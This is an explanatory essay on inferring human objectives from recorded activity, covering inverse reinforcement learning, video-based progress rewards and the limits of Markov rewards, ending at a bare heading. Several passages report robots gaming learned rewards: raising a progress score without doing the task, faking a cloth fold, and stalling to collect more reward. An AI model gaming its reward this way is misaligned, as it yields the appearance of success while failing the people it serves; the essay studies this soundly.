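# What recorded human activity can and cannot reveal about human objectives

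## How can a recording of someone acting be evidence of what they want?

Working out what people want from what they do is an old problem in several disciplines. Economists estimate consumers' preferences from their purchases, and psychologists try to infer what motivates an animal from its path through a maze. In machine learning, the problem is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). IRL researchers look for a reward function, a rule that formally represents someone's aims by giving a number to each step of behaviour. The person on the recording is the demonstrator, whether or not they mean to teach anyone, and the system that draws the inference is the learner. An objective is whatever the demonstrator is trying to bring about or preserve, including how they want it done.

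The problem has become practical because companies and laboratories now train robots and software assistants on very large collections of human video. In *Open-HumanWAM*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained a robot model on 50,000 hours of first-person footage of people using their hands. For a second model, they added 45,900 hours of such footage to a fixed 14,600 hours of robot data, and average success on 20 physical tasks rose from 20.0% to 30.5% without any tuning for those tasks. In an August 2026 press release, the robotics company Dyna Robotics said it had used over a million hours of human video to train its DYNA-2 model. Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model* describes a system for operating computers that the company trained on part of an 11-million-hour collection of screen recordings.

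Models of this kind mostly learn to predict the next movement or frame rather than the aim behind it, but guesses about aims still enter their training. Ma and colleagues condition their model on written descriptions, and a language model wrote the descriptions for their largest source of footage. A description such as "makes tea" is already a guess about purpose. Other methods go further and treat the last frame of a clip as the goal.

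### One minute in a shared kitchen

Suppose a camera on a shelf records one minute in a shared kitchen early in the morning. Someone comes in and switches on a kettle that still holds hot water. They reach past the nearest mug, take one from the back of the cupboard and drop in a tea bag. They lift the kettle from its base just before it boils and clicks off. They pour the water, spilling a little, turn the mug until its handle points at the wall, and wipe the counter. The clip ends before anyone drinks the tea.

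At least six factors could explain these movements. The person has a goal, presumably to make tea. They may respect a constraint on how they pursue it, such as not waking a child. They act on beliefs about the kitchen, which may be false. Their skill determines how well their movements match their intentions. Some of what they do is habit, and some of it may be for an audience.

| Movement in the clip | What might explain it |
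|---|---|
| Reaches past the nearest mug | The near one belongs to a housemate (constraint). The far one holds more (goal). They think the near one is dirty, rightly or wrongly (belief). |
| Lifts the kettle before it clicks off | A child is asleep next door and the click is loud (constraint). They want water below boiling, for green tea (goal). They have always done it (habit). |
| Spills a little | The kettle is heavy or the hand unsteady (skill). |
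| Turns the handle to the wall | Habit, or a wish that nobody should knock the mug over (goal). |
| Wipes the counter | They like it clean (goal). The house has a rule (constraint). The camera is in plain view (audience). |

Only the goals and constraints are part of the objective. Beliefs, skill and habit also shape the movement, but they aren't things the person wants. The audience is harder to classify, because wanting to look tidy is also an objective, but a different one from wanting a clean counter.

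An action is evidence for an objective when it is more probable if the person has that objective than if they do not. People switch on a kettle to make tea, make coffee or fill a hot-water bottle, so doing so is only weak evidence for any one of these over the others. Taking out a tea bag is strong evidence that the person is making tea, but it doesn't show whether the tea is for them or for somebody in the next room.

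### A model of acting step by step

To turn this into a calculation, researchers describe the situation as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) gives a standard version. At each moment the world is in some *state*, which here includes where the mug is, how hot the water is and where the person's hands are. The person takes an *action*, such as reaching or pouring. Transition probabilities specify how likely each next state is, given the current state and the action. For example, pouring nearly always fills the mug and sometimes also wets the counter. The *reward function* assigns a number to each step. An invented one for this kitchen might give 10 for making a mug of good tea, −3 for a loud click and −1 for a wet counter.

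The *discount factor*, written γ and lying between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards that come later. If $R_t$ is the reward at step $t$, the whole sequence is worth

$$G = R_0 + \gamma R_1 + \gamma^2 R_2 + \dots$$

Suppose two people both value weak tea now at 8 and strong tea three steps later at 10, before discounting. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, the first person values the strong tea at 10 × 0.9³, or about 7.3, and drinks at once, while the second, with γ = 0.95, values it at about 8.6 and waits. They like strong tea equally but differ in patience, so a learner cannot infer that someone prefers weak tea from seeing them take the tea bag out early without some idea of their γ.

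A *policy* is a rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, in every state. This includes states that the clip never reaches, such as a morning with no tea bags left. The clip shows only one sequence of states and actions that the demonstrator's policy produced. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) distinguish learners that see the agent's full policy from learners that see only sequences of states and actions. They consider the assumption that a learner sees the full policy too strong for many settings.

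### Running the model backwards

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) posed this problem for observed, optimal behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and identified its main difficulty, which is that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour. Skalse and colleagues describe an IRL algorithm as one that inverts a model of how the expert plans. This description is more useful for the tea clip because the learner needs a rule for how wants lead to movements before it can infer the wants behind the movements in the clip. An error in that rule leads to an error about the wants.

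Nobody makes tea optimally, so a rule on which people always pick the best option would break down at the first spill. A common replacement is the Boltzmann-rational model, on which people choose better options more often, though not always. In the form that Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, use for many kinds of human behaviour, and leaving out some detail, the probability of choosing option $c$ from a set of options $C$ under reward function $r$ is

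$$P(c \mid r, C) = \frac{e^{\beta\, r(c)}}{\sum_{c' \in C} e^{\beta\, r(c')}}$$

β measures how reliably a person chooses the better option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) explains that at β = 0 the person chooses completely at random, and that as β grows without limit, their chance of picking the best option approaches 100%.

A demonstrator can lift a kettle early or let it click off. If they want quiet, we can give lifting early a reward of 1 and letting it click a reward of 0. If the probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × reward), then with β = 1 they lift early with probability 2.718 / (2.718 + 1), or 0.73. With β = 3, the probability is 0.95. Someone who does not care either way has reward 0 for both options and lifts early half the time, whatever β is.

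The same model lets a learner infer what the person wants from what they do. The learner starts by giving "wants quiet" and "does not care" equal probability. After one clip of the person lifting the kettle early, Bayes' rule (with β = 1) raises the probability of "wants quiet" only to 0.73 / (0.73 + 0.50), or 0.59. Even if the person were a perfectly reliable chooser, it would rise only to two-thirds, because an indifferent person lifts the kettle early half the time anyway. With β = 1 and a fresh choice each day, seeing the same behaviour on five mornings raises the probability to 0.87, and on ten mornings to 0.98.

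When a task takes many steps, as making tea does, the number in the exponent has to include what follows from an action. Skalse and colleagues use the advantage, which is the expected discounted total reward for taking the action and then acting optimally, minus the expected discounted total for acting optimally throughout. It is zero for the best action and negative for anything worse.

With two options, the probability the formula gives for each choice depends only on the product of β and the difference in reward. A careful person with a mild liking for quiet (β = 2, difference 1) and a careless one with a strong liking (β = 1, difference 2) therefore both lift the kettle early 88% of the time. The learner also has to know what the options were. Jeon and colleagues point out that demonstrations leave the options implicit, and the learner may get them wrong. If every other mug was in the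 dishwasher, taking the one at the back doesn't show a preference for it.

The Boltzmann model is only one plausible account of imperfect choice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentions random-utility models, in which people always pick the option they value most, but how much they value each option varies between occasions. It also argues that accurate inference needs richer models of bounded rationality. Real mistakes are often systematic, as when someone who moved in last week opens the same wrong cupboard every morning. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) concludes that if the Boltzmann model cannot explain people's behaviour even when the reward is known, nobody will recover the correct reward from behaviour alone.

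### What a video leaves out

So far, the learner has been given both states and actions, which *A Survey of Imitation Learning* (2023) calls the prevailing paradigm in teaching machines by demonstration. A video gives the learner much less. *Towards Generalist Robot Learning from Internet Video* (2024) represents a clip as only a sequence of colour images and notes that it lacks labels for actions, rewards, goals and the ends of episodes.

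Engineers can partly reconstruct the actions with an inverse dynamics model, which guesses what someone did between one state and the next. This works well for computer screens, where the appearance of a "K" almost certainly means somebody pressed the K key. Standard Intelligence trained such a model on 40,000 hours of recordings labelled by contractors, then used it to label the 11-million-hour collection. But even on a screen, copying a passage shows up only when the person pastes it. The model needs later frames to label the copy, and a recording that stops before the paste may hold no trace of it. Actions in a kitchen are harder to infer. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that several actions may produce similar outcomes, and *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds that sight alone cannot fully determine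 forces and contact. Setting a mug down carefully and setting it down slowly can look the same. It may not even be clear whether a person acted at all, since a kettle's light can go out because someone pressed the switch or because the thermostat turned it off.

The shelf camera also has only one viewpoint, so while the person's hand is inside the cupboard, it films their back. *Recent Advances in Imitation Learning from Observation* (2019) rightly treats a mismatch of viewpoint as a technical obstacle to copying a movement. The larger problem for inferring objectives is that the person acts on beliefs the images don't show, such as who is asleep next door and which mug is dirty. If they wrongly believe the near mug is dirty and take the far one, a learner that assumes their beliefs are correct will conclude that they like the far mug better.

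Finally, somebody decides where a clip starts and ends. Ma and colleagues kept footage in which the hands were visible, cut it wherever the tracking of hands or camera jumped, trimmed stretches without hand movement from both ends of each piece, and discarded any piece in which fewer than 70% of the short windows they checked (32 frames, about a second) contained movement. Curation and selection reduced 104,289 hours of footage to 50,000. This is sensible for teaching a robot to grasp things, but it discards good evidence of what people want, since a person who stops by the door to listen for the child counts as idle. The movement labels cover only the hands, because Ma and colleagues judged body and head movement in such footage to be largely irrelevant to the task, so a glance towards the bedroom would have no label.

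### Too little data, or the wrong kind

A learner can go wrong about the kettle because it has too few observations or because it has the wrong kind. Manski (2022), in *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory*, calls these statistical problems and identification problems, following the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who introduced the term identification in 1949. Statistical problems shrink as observations accumulate, but identification problems would remain even with endless observations of the same kind. An objective is identifiable from a given kind of data if an unlimited supply of that data would determine it uniquely.

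The choice between "wants quiet" and "does not care" was a statistical problem that ten mornings of observation nearly settled. A third possibility is that the person is making green tea and lifts the kettle early to keep the water below boiling. If this hypothesis has the same rewards as "wants quiet", 1 for lifting early and 0 for letting it boil, then each morning's behaviour is equally probable under both. A learner that initially assigns the two equal probability will still do so after ten thousand mornings. Skalse and colleagues make the general point that no number of demonstrations can distinguish two reward functions that induce exactly the same behaviour.

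Skalse and colleagues also observe that the ambiguity is no problem when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in use. A robot that makes tea in this kitchen, for this person, with the child asleep, should lift the kettle early on either reading. In an empty house, the right action would depend on which reading is correct.

According to Manski, an identification problem can be addressed with either a different kind of data or a stronger assumption. The learner could use footage from a week when the child is away. A green-tea drinker should still lift the kettle early more often than not, while a parent who did so to let the child sleep would no longer have a reason to. Without such footage, the learner could assume, for example, that most people in the building drink black tea. It would then favour the sleeping-child explanation solely because of that assumption.

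## Does the last frame show what the person was after?

The simplest way to infer a goal from a recording is to look at the outcome state, which is the condition of the scene when the recording ends. The kitchen clip ends with a mug of tea on the counter, so a learner can assume that the person wanted a mug of tea there. Researchers who train robots on video often rely on the outcome state because every video has a last frame and finding it requires no labeling. To train a robot with it, though, they have to turn pictures into a reward function.

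### Comparing pictures with a goal

One method starts from a photograph of the finished task, called a goal image. Raw pixels are a poor basis for comparison, since a small shift of the camera changes nearly all of them. Researchers therefore use a neural network, written φ, that converts each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding. If $o_t$ is the picture at step $t$ and $g$ is the goal image, the reward for a step is the distance by which it brought the scene closer to the goal:

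$$r_t = \lVert \phi(o_t) - \phi(g) \rVert - \lVert \phi(o_{t+1}) - \phi(g) \rVert$$

A step that cuts the distance from 5 to 4 earns 1, and one that knocks the mug over and raises the distance from 4 to 7 earns −3.

In another method, engineers train a classifier on many pictures sorted into "finished" and "unfinished". The reward for a new picture is the logarithm of the classifier's estimated probability that it shows success, as in *SERL* (2024), a software suite for training robots. A picture rated 90% likely to show success gets a reward of about −0.1, and one rated 1% likely gets about −4.6. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) had already introduced a version that needs only examples of the finished state. It also distinguished tasks in which an event should happen at least once, at a set time, or at every step. Pictures of a finished mug of tea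 don't show whether the person wanted tea at some point or wanted it ready at eight o'clock.

Classifiers are easy to fool, so a robot trained to raise the classifier's output may end up in states that the classifier wrongly labels as success. Fu and colleagues reduce this problem by adding the states the robot visits to the "unfinished" examples and retraining the classifier throughout the robot's training.

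With both methods, a person supplies the goal by picking the pictures. That is reasonable for an engineer who wants a robot to do a particular job, but it does not recover anybody's objective from a recording. Researchers have also tried to learn more from the recordings themselves. *Unsupervised Perceptual Rewards for Imitation Learning* (2016), an early example, presents vision-based rewards learned from a few human demonstrations of pouring and opening a door. The door reward was good enough to train a real robot. Later methods use the order of the frames, which every video provides.

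### Counting frames to the end

In 2022, Ma, Sodhani and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Universal Visual Reward and Representation via Value-Implicit Pre-Training*, introduced a method known as VIP. They trained it on Ego4D, a large collection of first-person video, without any labels for actions. Each frame costs one unit until the goal frame, which costs nothing. Leaving discounting aside, the value of a frame is then minus the number of frames between it and the goal:

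$$V(o_t) = -(T - t)$$

Here $T$ is the number of the last frame. The value of each frame should be one less than the value of the next, so training can push pairs of neighbouring frames towards this rule without counting to the end of the video. Since VIP defines value as minus the distance between embeddings, a picture's distance from the goal image comes to represent how long people usually take to get from what the picture shows to the goal.

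A standard planning program that used VIP as its reward solved about 30% of simulated robot tasks, and about 45% when it could search for longer. With rewards from other pre-trained networks, longer searching made the results worse because the program found behaviour that scored well without doing the task.

VIP's training procedure cuts stretches out of a video and treats the final frame of each as a goal, since any stretch of a video is itself a valid video. A stretch of the kitchen clip might end with the kettle in mid-air, which is not what the person was after. This does no harm if the network is only learning how far apart two moments are, but reading such a frame as something the person wanted would be a mistake. To use the trained network, an engineer still has to supply a goal image, and that image specifies the objective.

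Liu, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *TimeRewarder*, drop the goal image. Their network looks at two frames, numbered $u$ and $v$, from a video with $T$ frames and predicts how much of the video lies between them:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v - u}{T - 1}$$

The result is negative when the later frame comes first, so the network also learns to recognize lost progress. A score built this way is called a progress reward. On ten simulated manipulation tasks, with 100 videos for each, robots trained with TimeRewarder and a success signal reached nearly perfect success on nine. They also did better on nine of the ten than robots trained on the benchmark's hand-written reward. However, scripted programs generated the videos, which therefore lacked the pauses and detours common in footage of people.

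### When time passes but the task stands still

Counting frames assumes that the last frame is the goal, that later frames are better than earlier ones, and that the demonstrator wasted no time. Liu and colleagues build these assumptions into their theoretical justification, which takes the goal state as given, assigns a penalty of one to each step before it, and assumes the expert follows the optimal policy. Under those conditions, the number of frames remaining exactly equals the total penalty for reaching the goal.

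People do not usually act that way. Suppose a clip of someone making tea has 100 frames, and the tea bag is in the mug at frame 50. That frame has a value of −50 and a progress score of 50/100, or 0.50. Now suppose the person's phone rings just after frame 50 and they talk for 40 frames before going back to the tea.

| Moment | Frames left | Value | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tea bag in the mug, no call | 50 | −50 | 0.50 |
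| Tea bag in the mug, call about to start | 90 | −90 | 0.36 |
| Tea bag in the mug, call just over | 50 | −50 | 0.64 |

The mug is in the same condition in all three rows. The call lowers the value of frame 50 and of every frame before it. The call also counts as progress, since the score rises by more than a quarter of the whole task while the tea stands untouched. Discounting reduces the error, but with a discount factor of 0.99 the call still lowers the value of frame 50 from about −40 to about −60.

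If the camera shows only the mug, all 40 frames of the call look alike, and a network that sees one frame at a time must give them all the same value, around −70. Liu and colleagues describe the same problem when a hand reaches towards a drawer and later draws back from it. The two frames look the same, but one is four steps from the end and the other is one step from it, so the network outputs about 2.5 for both. They suggest giving the network several recent frames, and they list tasks with frequent back-and-forth movement as a current limitation.

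Some errors from counting frames probably average out over many videos. Phone calls come at random moments, so over a thousand clips they would stretch the scale without much disturbing the order of the stages. Delays that come at the same point every time, such as the wait for a kettle to boil, do not average out. In *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a survey from July 2026, Zhang, Wu and colleagues list waiting, searching and careful alignment as causes of long plateaus, and argue that models should not assume a fixed rate of progress. Somebody who waits three minutes for tea to brew is doing exactly what the task requires, though the picture barely changes.

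Sometimes the later frame is plainly worse. In *Event2Reward* (October 2026), Nie, Fan and colleagues give the example of a robot lifting a cup onto a shelf when the cup slips and falls back onto the table. The robot has clearly lost ground, even though it is hard to say what percentage of the task remains. Nie and colleagues therefore collected about 100,000 records of real robots at work and had a language model and human annotators mark where progress stalled, went backwards or recovered. Their network learns from comparisons based on these marks and from elapsed time in successful runs without such events.

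Their tests show why they kept elapsed time. A network that continued its training on the comparisons alone agreed with more of them than one trained on time alone (59% against 42%), but its scores fell within a range of about 0.002, far too narrow to guide a robot. With both kinds of training, it agreed with 54% and used about half of the scale. On four simulated tasks, robots guided by the combined network averaged 36.7% success over the course of training, against 19.6% for time alone. Elapsed time is still useful for setting the scale of the scores, even when it is wrong about particular moments. The corrections, though, come from annotators who had read the task instruction. Someone who had not been told that the cup belonged on the shelf could have mistaken its return to the table for success.

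### What else the last frame contains

Even when the demonstrator wasted no time and the clip ends at the right moment, the last frame includes results the person wasn't after. The kitchen clip ends with tea in the mug, but also with a used tea bag, less water in the kettle and a damp patch on the counter. The person presumably wanted only the tea, but nothing in the frame marks it as the goal.

With four such features, there are 15 possible goals, because the person might have wanted any one of them or any combination. The choice of goal matters once a robot acts on it. A robot that pursued damp counters would pour water on them, and one that pursued used tea bags could dunk them in the sink without touching a mug.

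Several videos of the same task help narrow down the goal. Suppose the counter has an independent 50% chance of ending up damp each morning. The chance that it is damp at the end of five videos from different mornings is 1 in 32, so a learner that keeps only what all the endings share will probably discard the damp counter, which leaves seven possible goals. The tea bag and the missing water are an identification problem, because every video of someone making tea from a bag and a kettle ends with both. Even 500 such videos would not rule out either one. A video of someone using loose leaves would rule out the tea bag.

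The same rule can also discard something the person wanted. If they like a dry counter but the phone rings one morning before they wipe it, that recording ends with a wet counter, and the learner drops the dry counter from the goal.

A label in words avoids much of this problem. "Makes tea" picks out the tea and leaves out the tea bag, the water and the damp patch, though the label writer is still guessing which features mattered. Zhang and colleagues note that language can also omit the physical details of a task, especially a long one, while a goal image captures them but depends on the camera angle, the look of the objects and the layout of the room. A learner given only "makes tea" cannot tell whether the person wanted the counter dry or how strong they like their tea. Nor can it tell how they wanted the job done, which the last frame may not show either.

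Researchers also have to check that a system uses the label at all. Zhang and colleagues describe tests that pair a video with the wrong instruction to see whether the progress score changes. If the score still climbs smoothly through a tea-making video labelled "wash the dishes", it reflects the passage of time or the general activity in the video.

### Rewarding the movement of objects

Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, reject valuing a frame by how many frames remain until the end of the video. They point out that people hesitate, interrupt one job to do another and otherwise take longer than necessary, and that each delay lowers the value of every earlier frame. Large video collections also contain mostly successful attempts, so a network trained on them may reward a robot for looking like the demonstrators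 even when it has not achieved what they did. A network trained on videos of human hands also has to judge images of a robot arm.

Their alternative scores one step at a time. From two collections of first-person video, Ego4D and Epic Kitchens, they retrieve clips whose labels match a task such as "open microwave". Software finds the relevant object and tracks a grid of points on it from frame to frame. They then train a network to predict where each point will move next. When the robot makes an attempt, the same software tracks the points on the object in front of it, and the reward for each step is

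$$r_t = \sum_{p} \max\left(\frac{\Delta p^{\text{pred}} \cdot \Delta p^{\text{track}}}{\lVert \Delta p^{\text{pred}} \rVert \, \lVert \Delta p^{\text{track}} \rVert},\ 0\right)$$

Here $\Delta p^{\text{pred}}$ is the predicted movement of a point and $\Delta p^{\text{track}}$ is its actual movement. The fraction is 1 when the two have the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles, and opposite movements also count as 0. The robot gets a reward if the microwave door swings the way doors swing in the videos, but not if it misses the handle and pulls back, because then the door does not move.

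Verghese and Atkeson compared this reward with VIP on a real robot arm. For each task, they first trained the robot to imitate ten demonstrations given by remote control. It then spent between an hour and an hour and a half making 100 practice attempts, learning from one of the two rewards. They repeated this three times for each reward and task, and tested each resulting policy 20 times.

| Task | After imitation only | After practice with VIP | After practice with point motion |
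|---|---|---|---|
| Open a microwave by its handle | 45.0% | 23.3% | 76.7% |
| Fold a cloth corner to corner | 45.0% | 8.3% | 73.3% |
| Wipe coffee grounds off a counter into a bin | 40.0% | 21.7% | 56.7% |

Practising with VIP made the robot worse than not practising. Verghese and Atkeson trace part of this to false rewards. When the robot missed the microwave handle but still made the motion of opening the door, it received some reward. In one cloth-folding run, the robot learned to skip the first corner, move its gripper straight to the opposite corner and stop there. The goal image showed the gripper above two stacked corners, so the robot had matched the gripper's position without folding the cloth. VIP had rewarded the gripper's position in the last frame, although the person's aim was a folded cloth.

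The comparison is less even than it looks in the table. VIP is one general model that takes a goal image for any task, while Verghese and Atkeson trained their network separately for each task. There were also only three runs, and VIP's results on the microwave varied widely between them (23.3%, plus or minus 32.1 points). In simulation, where the robot had 300,000 steps of practice, the two rewards worked about equally well for opening a cabinet, though point motion was again better for the microwave.

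Verghese and Atkeson say their network learns the demonstrators' short-term preferences, but it actually predicts how objects usually move. If people often spilled a little when pouring, spilling would be part of the usual motion. The method also depends heavily on the task label, which determines which object the software tracks. When they removed this object selection step and had the network follow every point in the scene, the reward became noisier and the simulated robot learned more slowly. The method also still partly relies on elapsed time, because the network receives the fraction of the clip that has passed. A phone call during the task changes that fraction unless it happens to be trimmed from the clip.

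In an early version of the training, the robot earned a reward between 0 and 1 at every step, and completing the task ended the attempt. The robot put off finishing and kept moving the objects about to collect more reward. Verghese and Atkeson fixed this by subtracting one from every reward, so that extra steps lowered the total reward. The fix works, but the penalty for taking longer and the rule for when a task is complete both came from the experimenters, not from the videos.

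### Does a better robot mean a recovered objective?

Most of the evidence for these methods is that robots trained with them succeed more often. This shows that a reward is useful for training, but not that it matches what the people in the videos wanted. Zhang and colleagues similarly argue that a robot's better performance does not show that a reward tracks progress faithfully, because performance also depends on how the robot explores, how its policy is built and how the experimenters reset the scene.

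In some experiments, the learned score cannot supply the objective even in principle. Nie and colleagues add their progress score $p$ to an ordinary reward for completing the task, in the form $\gamma p_{t+1} - p_t$ at each step. Over a whole attempt, these additions cancel in pairs:

$$(\gamma p_1 - p_0) + \gamma(\gamma p_2 - p_1) + \gamma^2(\gamma p_3 - p_2) + \dots = -p_0$$

The last term vanishes because Nie and colleagues set the score to zero when the attempt ends. The total is then $-p_0$ whatever the robot does, so even a wrong score cannot change which policy is best. It can only speed up or slow down the search. They report that it sped up training, with robots using the score succeeding on 60.0% of attempts at three precise insertion tasks after 30 minutes, compared with 37.8% for the strongest rival learned reward. The ordinary reward determined what counted as success.

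A harder test is to give the robot nothing but the score to learn from. *SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) did this on 40 tasks, using models that watch the robot and estimate its progress towards a goal written in words. When GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2025, gave the score, robots often learned to raise it without doing the task, and they reached 50% success on only seven and five tasks respectively. With the paper's own model, trained for this purpose, robots reached 50% success on 24 tasks. When the researchers left realistic imperfect attempts out of its training, that model gave inflated scores to scenes that merely looked close to the goal, and robots again exploited the error.

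Even this test only checks whether the robot reaches a goal that the experimenters chose. A robot that opens the microwave passes, whether the people in the videos wanted to heat their lunch, take out a cup of tea or clean the inside of the door. Every reward that gets the door open scores equally well, so the success rate cannot show which of these objectives the people had.

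## Do people care how a task is done, and can the outcome show it?

Two video clips can end with the same clean table even though one person swept the crumbs into a cupped hand and the other swept them onto the floor, out of frame. A learner that treats the last frame as the goal would infer the same objective for both people, and would miss a difference that anyone sharing the second person's kitchen would notice.

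Here the manner of cleaning changed the outcome, and a wider shot would have caught it. But often the manner leaves no visible trace. Someone who clears a table at midnight may stack the plates quietly because others are asleep, or wait until a guest has finished before taking their plate. The room looks the same afterwards as if they had done neither. People may also value a way of doing something for itself. Someone who likes kneading dough by hand may turn down a machine that makes an identical loaf. Film of the whole evening would show the quiet stacking, but film of the kneading wouldn't show whether the person enjoys it or has no machine.

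### Rewards on endings, steps and sequences

The formal models differ in which of these preferences they can represent. The simplest reward function gives the whole activity a reward of $R(s_T)$, which depends only on the final state, $s_T$. It can represent a wish for a clean floor if the state includes the floor, but not a wish for quiet, because the quiet and noisy ways of clearing the table end in the same state and so get the same reward.

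Researchers call the reward function of a Markov decision process a Markov reward because the reward at each step depends on that step and not on earlier ones. It can represent a preference for quiet by subtracting points for each clatter.

Some preferences depend on how the steps fit together. Suppose a parent wants the table wiped and then the floor swept, and wants each of two children, Ada and Ben, to do one of the jobs. The parent doesn't mind who does which. The state records which surfaces are dirty, and the action is the choice of child. If $r(T, A)$ is the reward for asking Ada to do the table, $r(F, B)$ the reward for asking Ben to do the floor, and so on, then

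$$[r(T,A) + r(F,B)] + [r(T,B) + r(F,A)] = [r(T,A) + r(F,A)] + [r(T,B) + r(F,B)]$$

The left side adds the scores of the two fair arrangements, and the right side adds the scores of the two in which one child does everything. Both sides add up the same four numbers, so the fair arrangements cannot both score higher than the unfair ones, and no choice of the four numbers can represent what the parent wants. Discounting doesn't change this, because it shrinks every floor reward by the same factor.

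A reward on the whole trajectory, the full sequence of states and actions, can be 1 if both children took part and 0 otherwise. If the state describes only the room's current condition, the three kinds of reward compare as follows.

| Preference | Reward on the final state | Reward on single steps | Reward on the whole trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crumbs on the floor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No clatter at midnight | No | Yes | Yes |
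| Dough kneaded by hand | No | Yes | Yes |
| One job for each child | No | No | Yes |

The children's case has the same structure as an example in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021), in which an agent with two actions must take a different one in each of two states. The paper uses this example to prove that some tasks have no Markov reward, and shows that this is true whether tasks are specified as a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, or a ranking of trajectories. In another of its examples, an agent on a grid may go in any of four directions as long as it always keeps to the same one. If the state is only the agent's position, no step-by-step reward makes exactly those four policies best.

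Such tasks also occur among randomly generated ones. Abel and colleagues give an efficient procedure that either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists. They ran it on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tried, mostly in environments with four states and three actions. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share with a suitable reward fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. Because the sets were random rather than drawn from human preferences, these results don't show how many real preferences have the problem. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives exact conditions under which a Markov reward can express a given ranking of policies.

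Including more information in the state often helps. If the state also records who wiped the table, a reward of 1 for asking the other child to sweep the floor is enough. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) notes that a simple way of constructing such states can resolve a counterexample of this kind. But someone still has to know what is worth recording, and a photograph of a clean room doesn't show who cleaned it. Pooling video from many homes raises another difficulty. Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single one that works in all of them.

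### Correcting a robot that was going to succeed

Studies in which people correct robots give some evidence that people care about the path as well as where it ends. In *Learning Preferences for Manipulation Tasks from Online Coactive Feedback* (Jain, Sharma and colleagues, 2016), a robot proposes a path for moving an object, and the user either picks a better one from a list or shifts a point along the path. The robot learns from each correction only that one path is better than another, and the user never has to demonstrate the ideal movement.

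Jain and colleagues tested planning methods on tasks that included moving a carton of eggs, moving a knife near a person, and moving water near a laptop. They had experts rate paths from 1 to 5, then scored each method by dividing the rating of its top choice by the rating of the best path available. A standard planner, which looks only for a path that reaches the goal without collisions, averaged only 0.40 on supermarket checkout tasks and 0.38 on household tasks. Preferences that the researchers had written in by hand scored 0.57 and 0.44, while the method that learned from feedback averaged 0.89 and 0.85 over 20 rounds.

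In a checkout trial, five people each trained the robot until they were satisfied, then rated their own results and the others'. The two ratings differed by 0.6 points on average, which Jain and colleagues interpret as a marginal difference in taste. But two of the five rated the others' results above their own, so some of the gap probably reflects how well each person taught the robot. The evidence for shared preferences, such as keeping eggs low and upright, looks much stronger.

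Losey, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Interaction as Communication*, let people push the robot's arm while it was moving. The robot carried a cup from one fixed position to another, but it tilted the cup, lifted it too high or took it over a laptop. Their model of the person's reward for the movement is

$$r = \theta \cdot \phi - \lambda \lVert u_h \rVert^2$$

Here φ lists features of the movement such as the cup's angle, θ says how much the person cares about each, and $u_h$ is the force the person applies. Pushing takes effort, so a push is evidence that the person minds the current path enough to intervene. One version of the robot used the pushes to update its estimate of θ, while the other gave way and then went back to its original path. Ten people tried both. They pushed less and for less time with the learning robot, and rated it 5.1 out of 7 for how well it understood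 what they wanted, compared with 1.7 for the other.

The experiment shows that people can use touch to convey a preferred way of doing a task. It is weaker evidence that they had a preference of their own, because Losey and colleagues chose the correct path and showed it to participants beforehand. They did so because each participant might have had a different objective, which the researchers could not measure. In their second study, with twelve people, participants who pressed the cup down towards the table often tilted it by accident, and a robot that learned from every change treated the tilt as intentional. Learning only from the feature that changed most worked better when the path had two errors, but gave mixed results when it had one.

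### Valuing the way itself

In the robot studies, the preferred path also makes accidents less likely, since a level cup doesn't spill and a knife kept at a distance doesn't cut anyone. These may therefore be preferences about outcomes, including bad outcomes that could have happened but didn't. Economic research on procedural utility offers better evidence on whether people value a process for itself. Frey, Benz and Stutzer (2003), in *Introducing Procedural Utility*, use the term for the well-being people get from the conditions and processes that lead to an outcome, apart from the outcome itself.

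One study they review is of people in court-ordered arbitration, who could accept the award or go to trial. Their choice depended partly on the size of the award relative to the claim, but much more on whether they thought the procedure was fair. Another study draws on more than 6,000 interviews in Switzerland, where citizens have stronger rights to launch and vote on referendums in some cantons than in others. Foreigners live with the results but can't take part. After allowing for income, employment and other characteristics, stronger rights went with higher life satisfaction in both groups, and the effect was about three times larger for citizens. Frey and colleagues attribute the difference to the value of taking part. That is a reasonable reading, although citizens and foreigners may differ in ways the survey didn't measure.

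An economist might count a fair procedure as one more outcome. Frey and colleagues accept this if "outcome" means everything people value, but point out that economic models in practice use a narrower definition, often money. Robot learning has a similar mismatch. One could define the outcome state to include how it came about, but the last frame of a video would then not fully show it.

Voting and arbitration are very different from kitchen work, and the definition in *Introducing Procedural Utility* concerns institutions and how they treat people. A later paper, *Beyond outcomes* (Frey and Stutzer, 2005), also counts the utility people get from activities towards which they have an intrinsic attitude, which would cover someone who likes kneading. *Process Utility and the Effect of Inaction Frames* reports that people's choices between two options can reverse when the only change is whether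 they get an option by acting or by doing nothing.

### Grading the handling as well as the result

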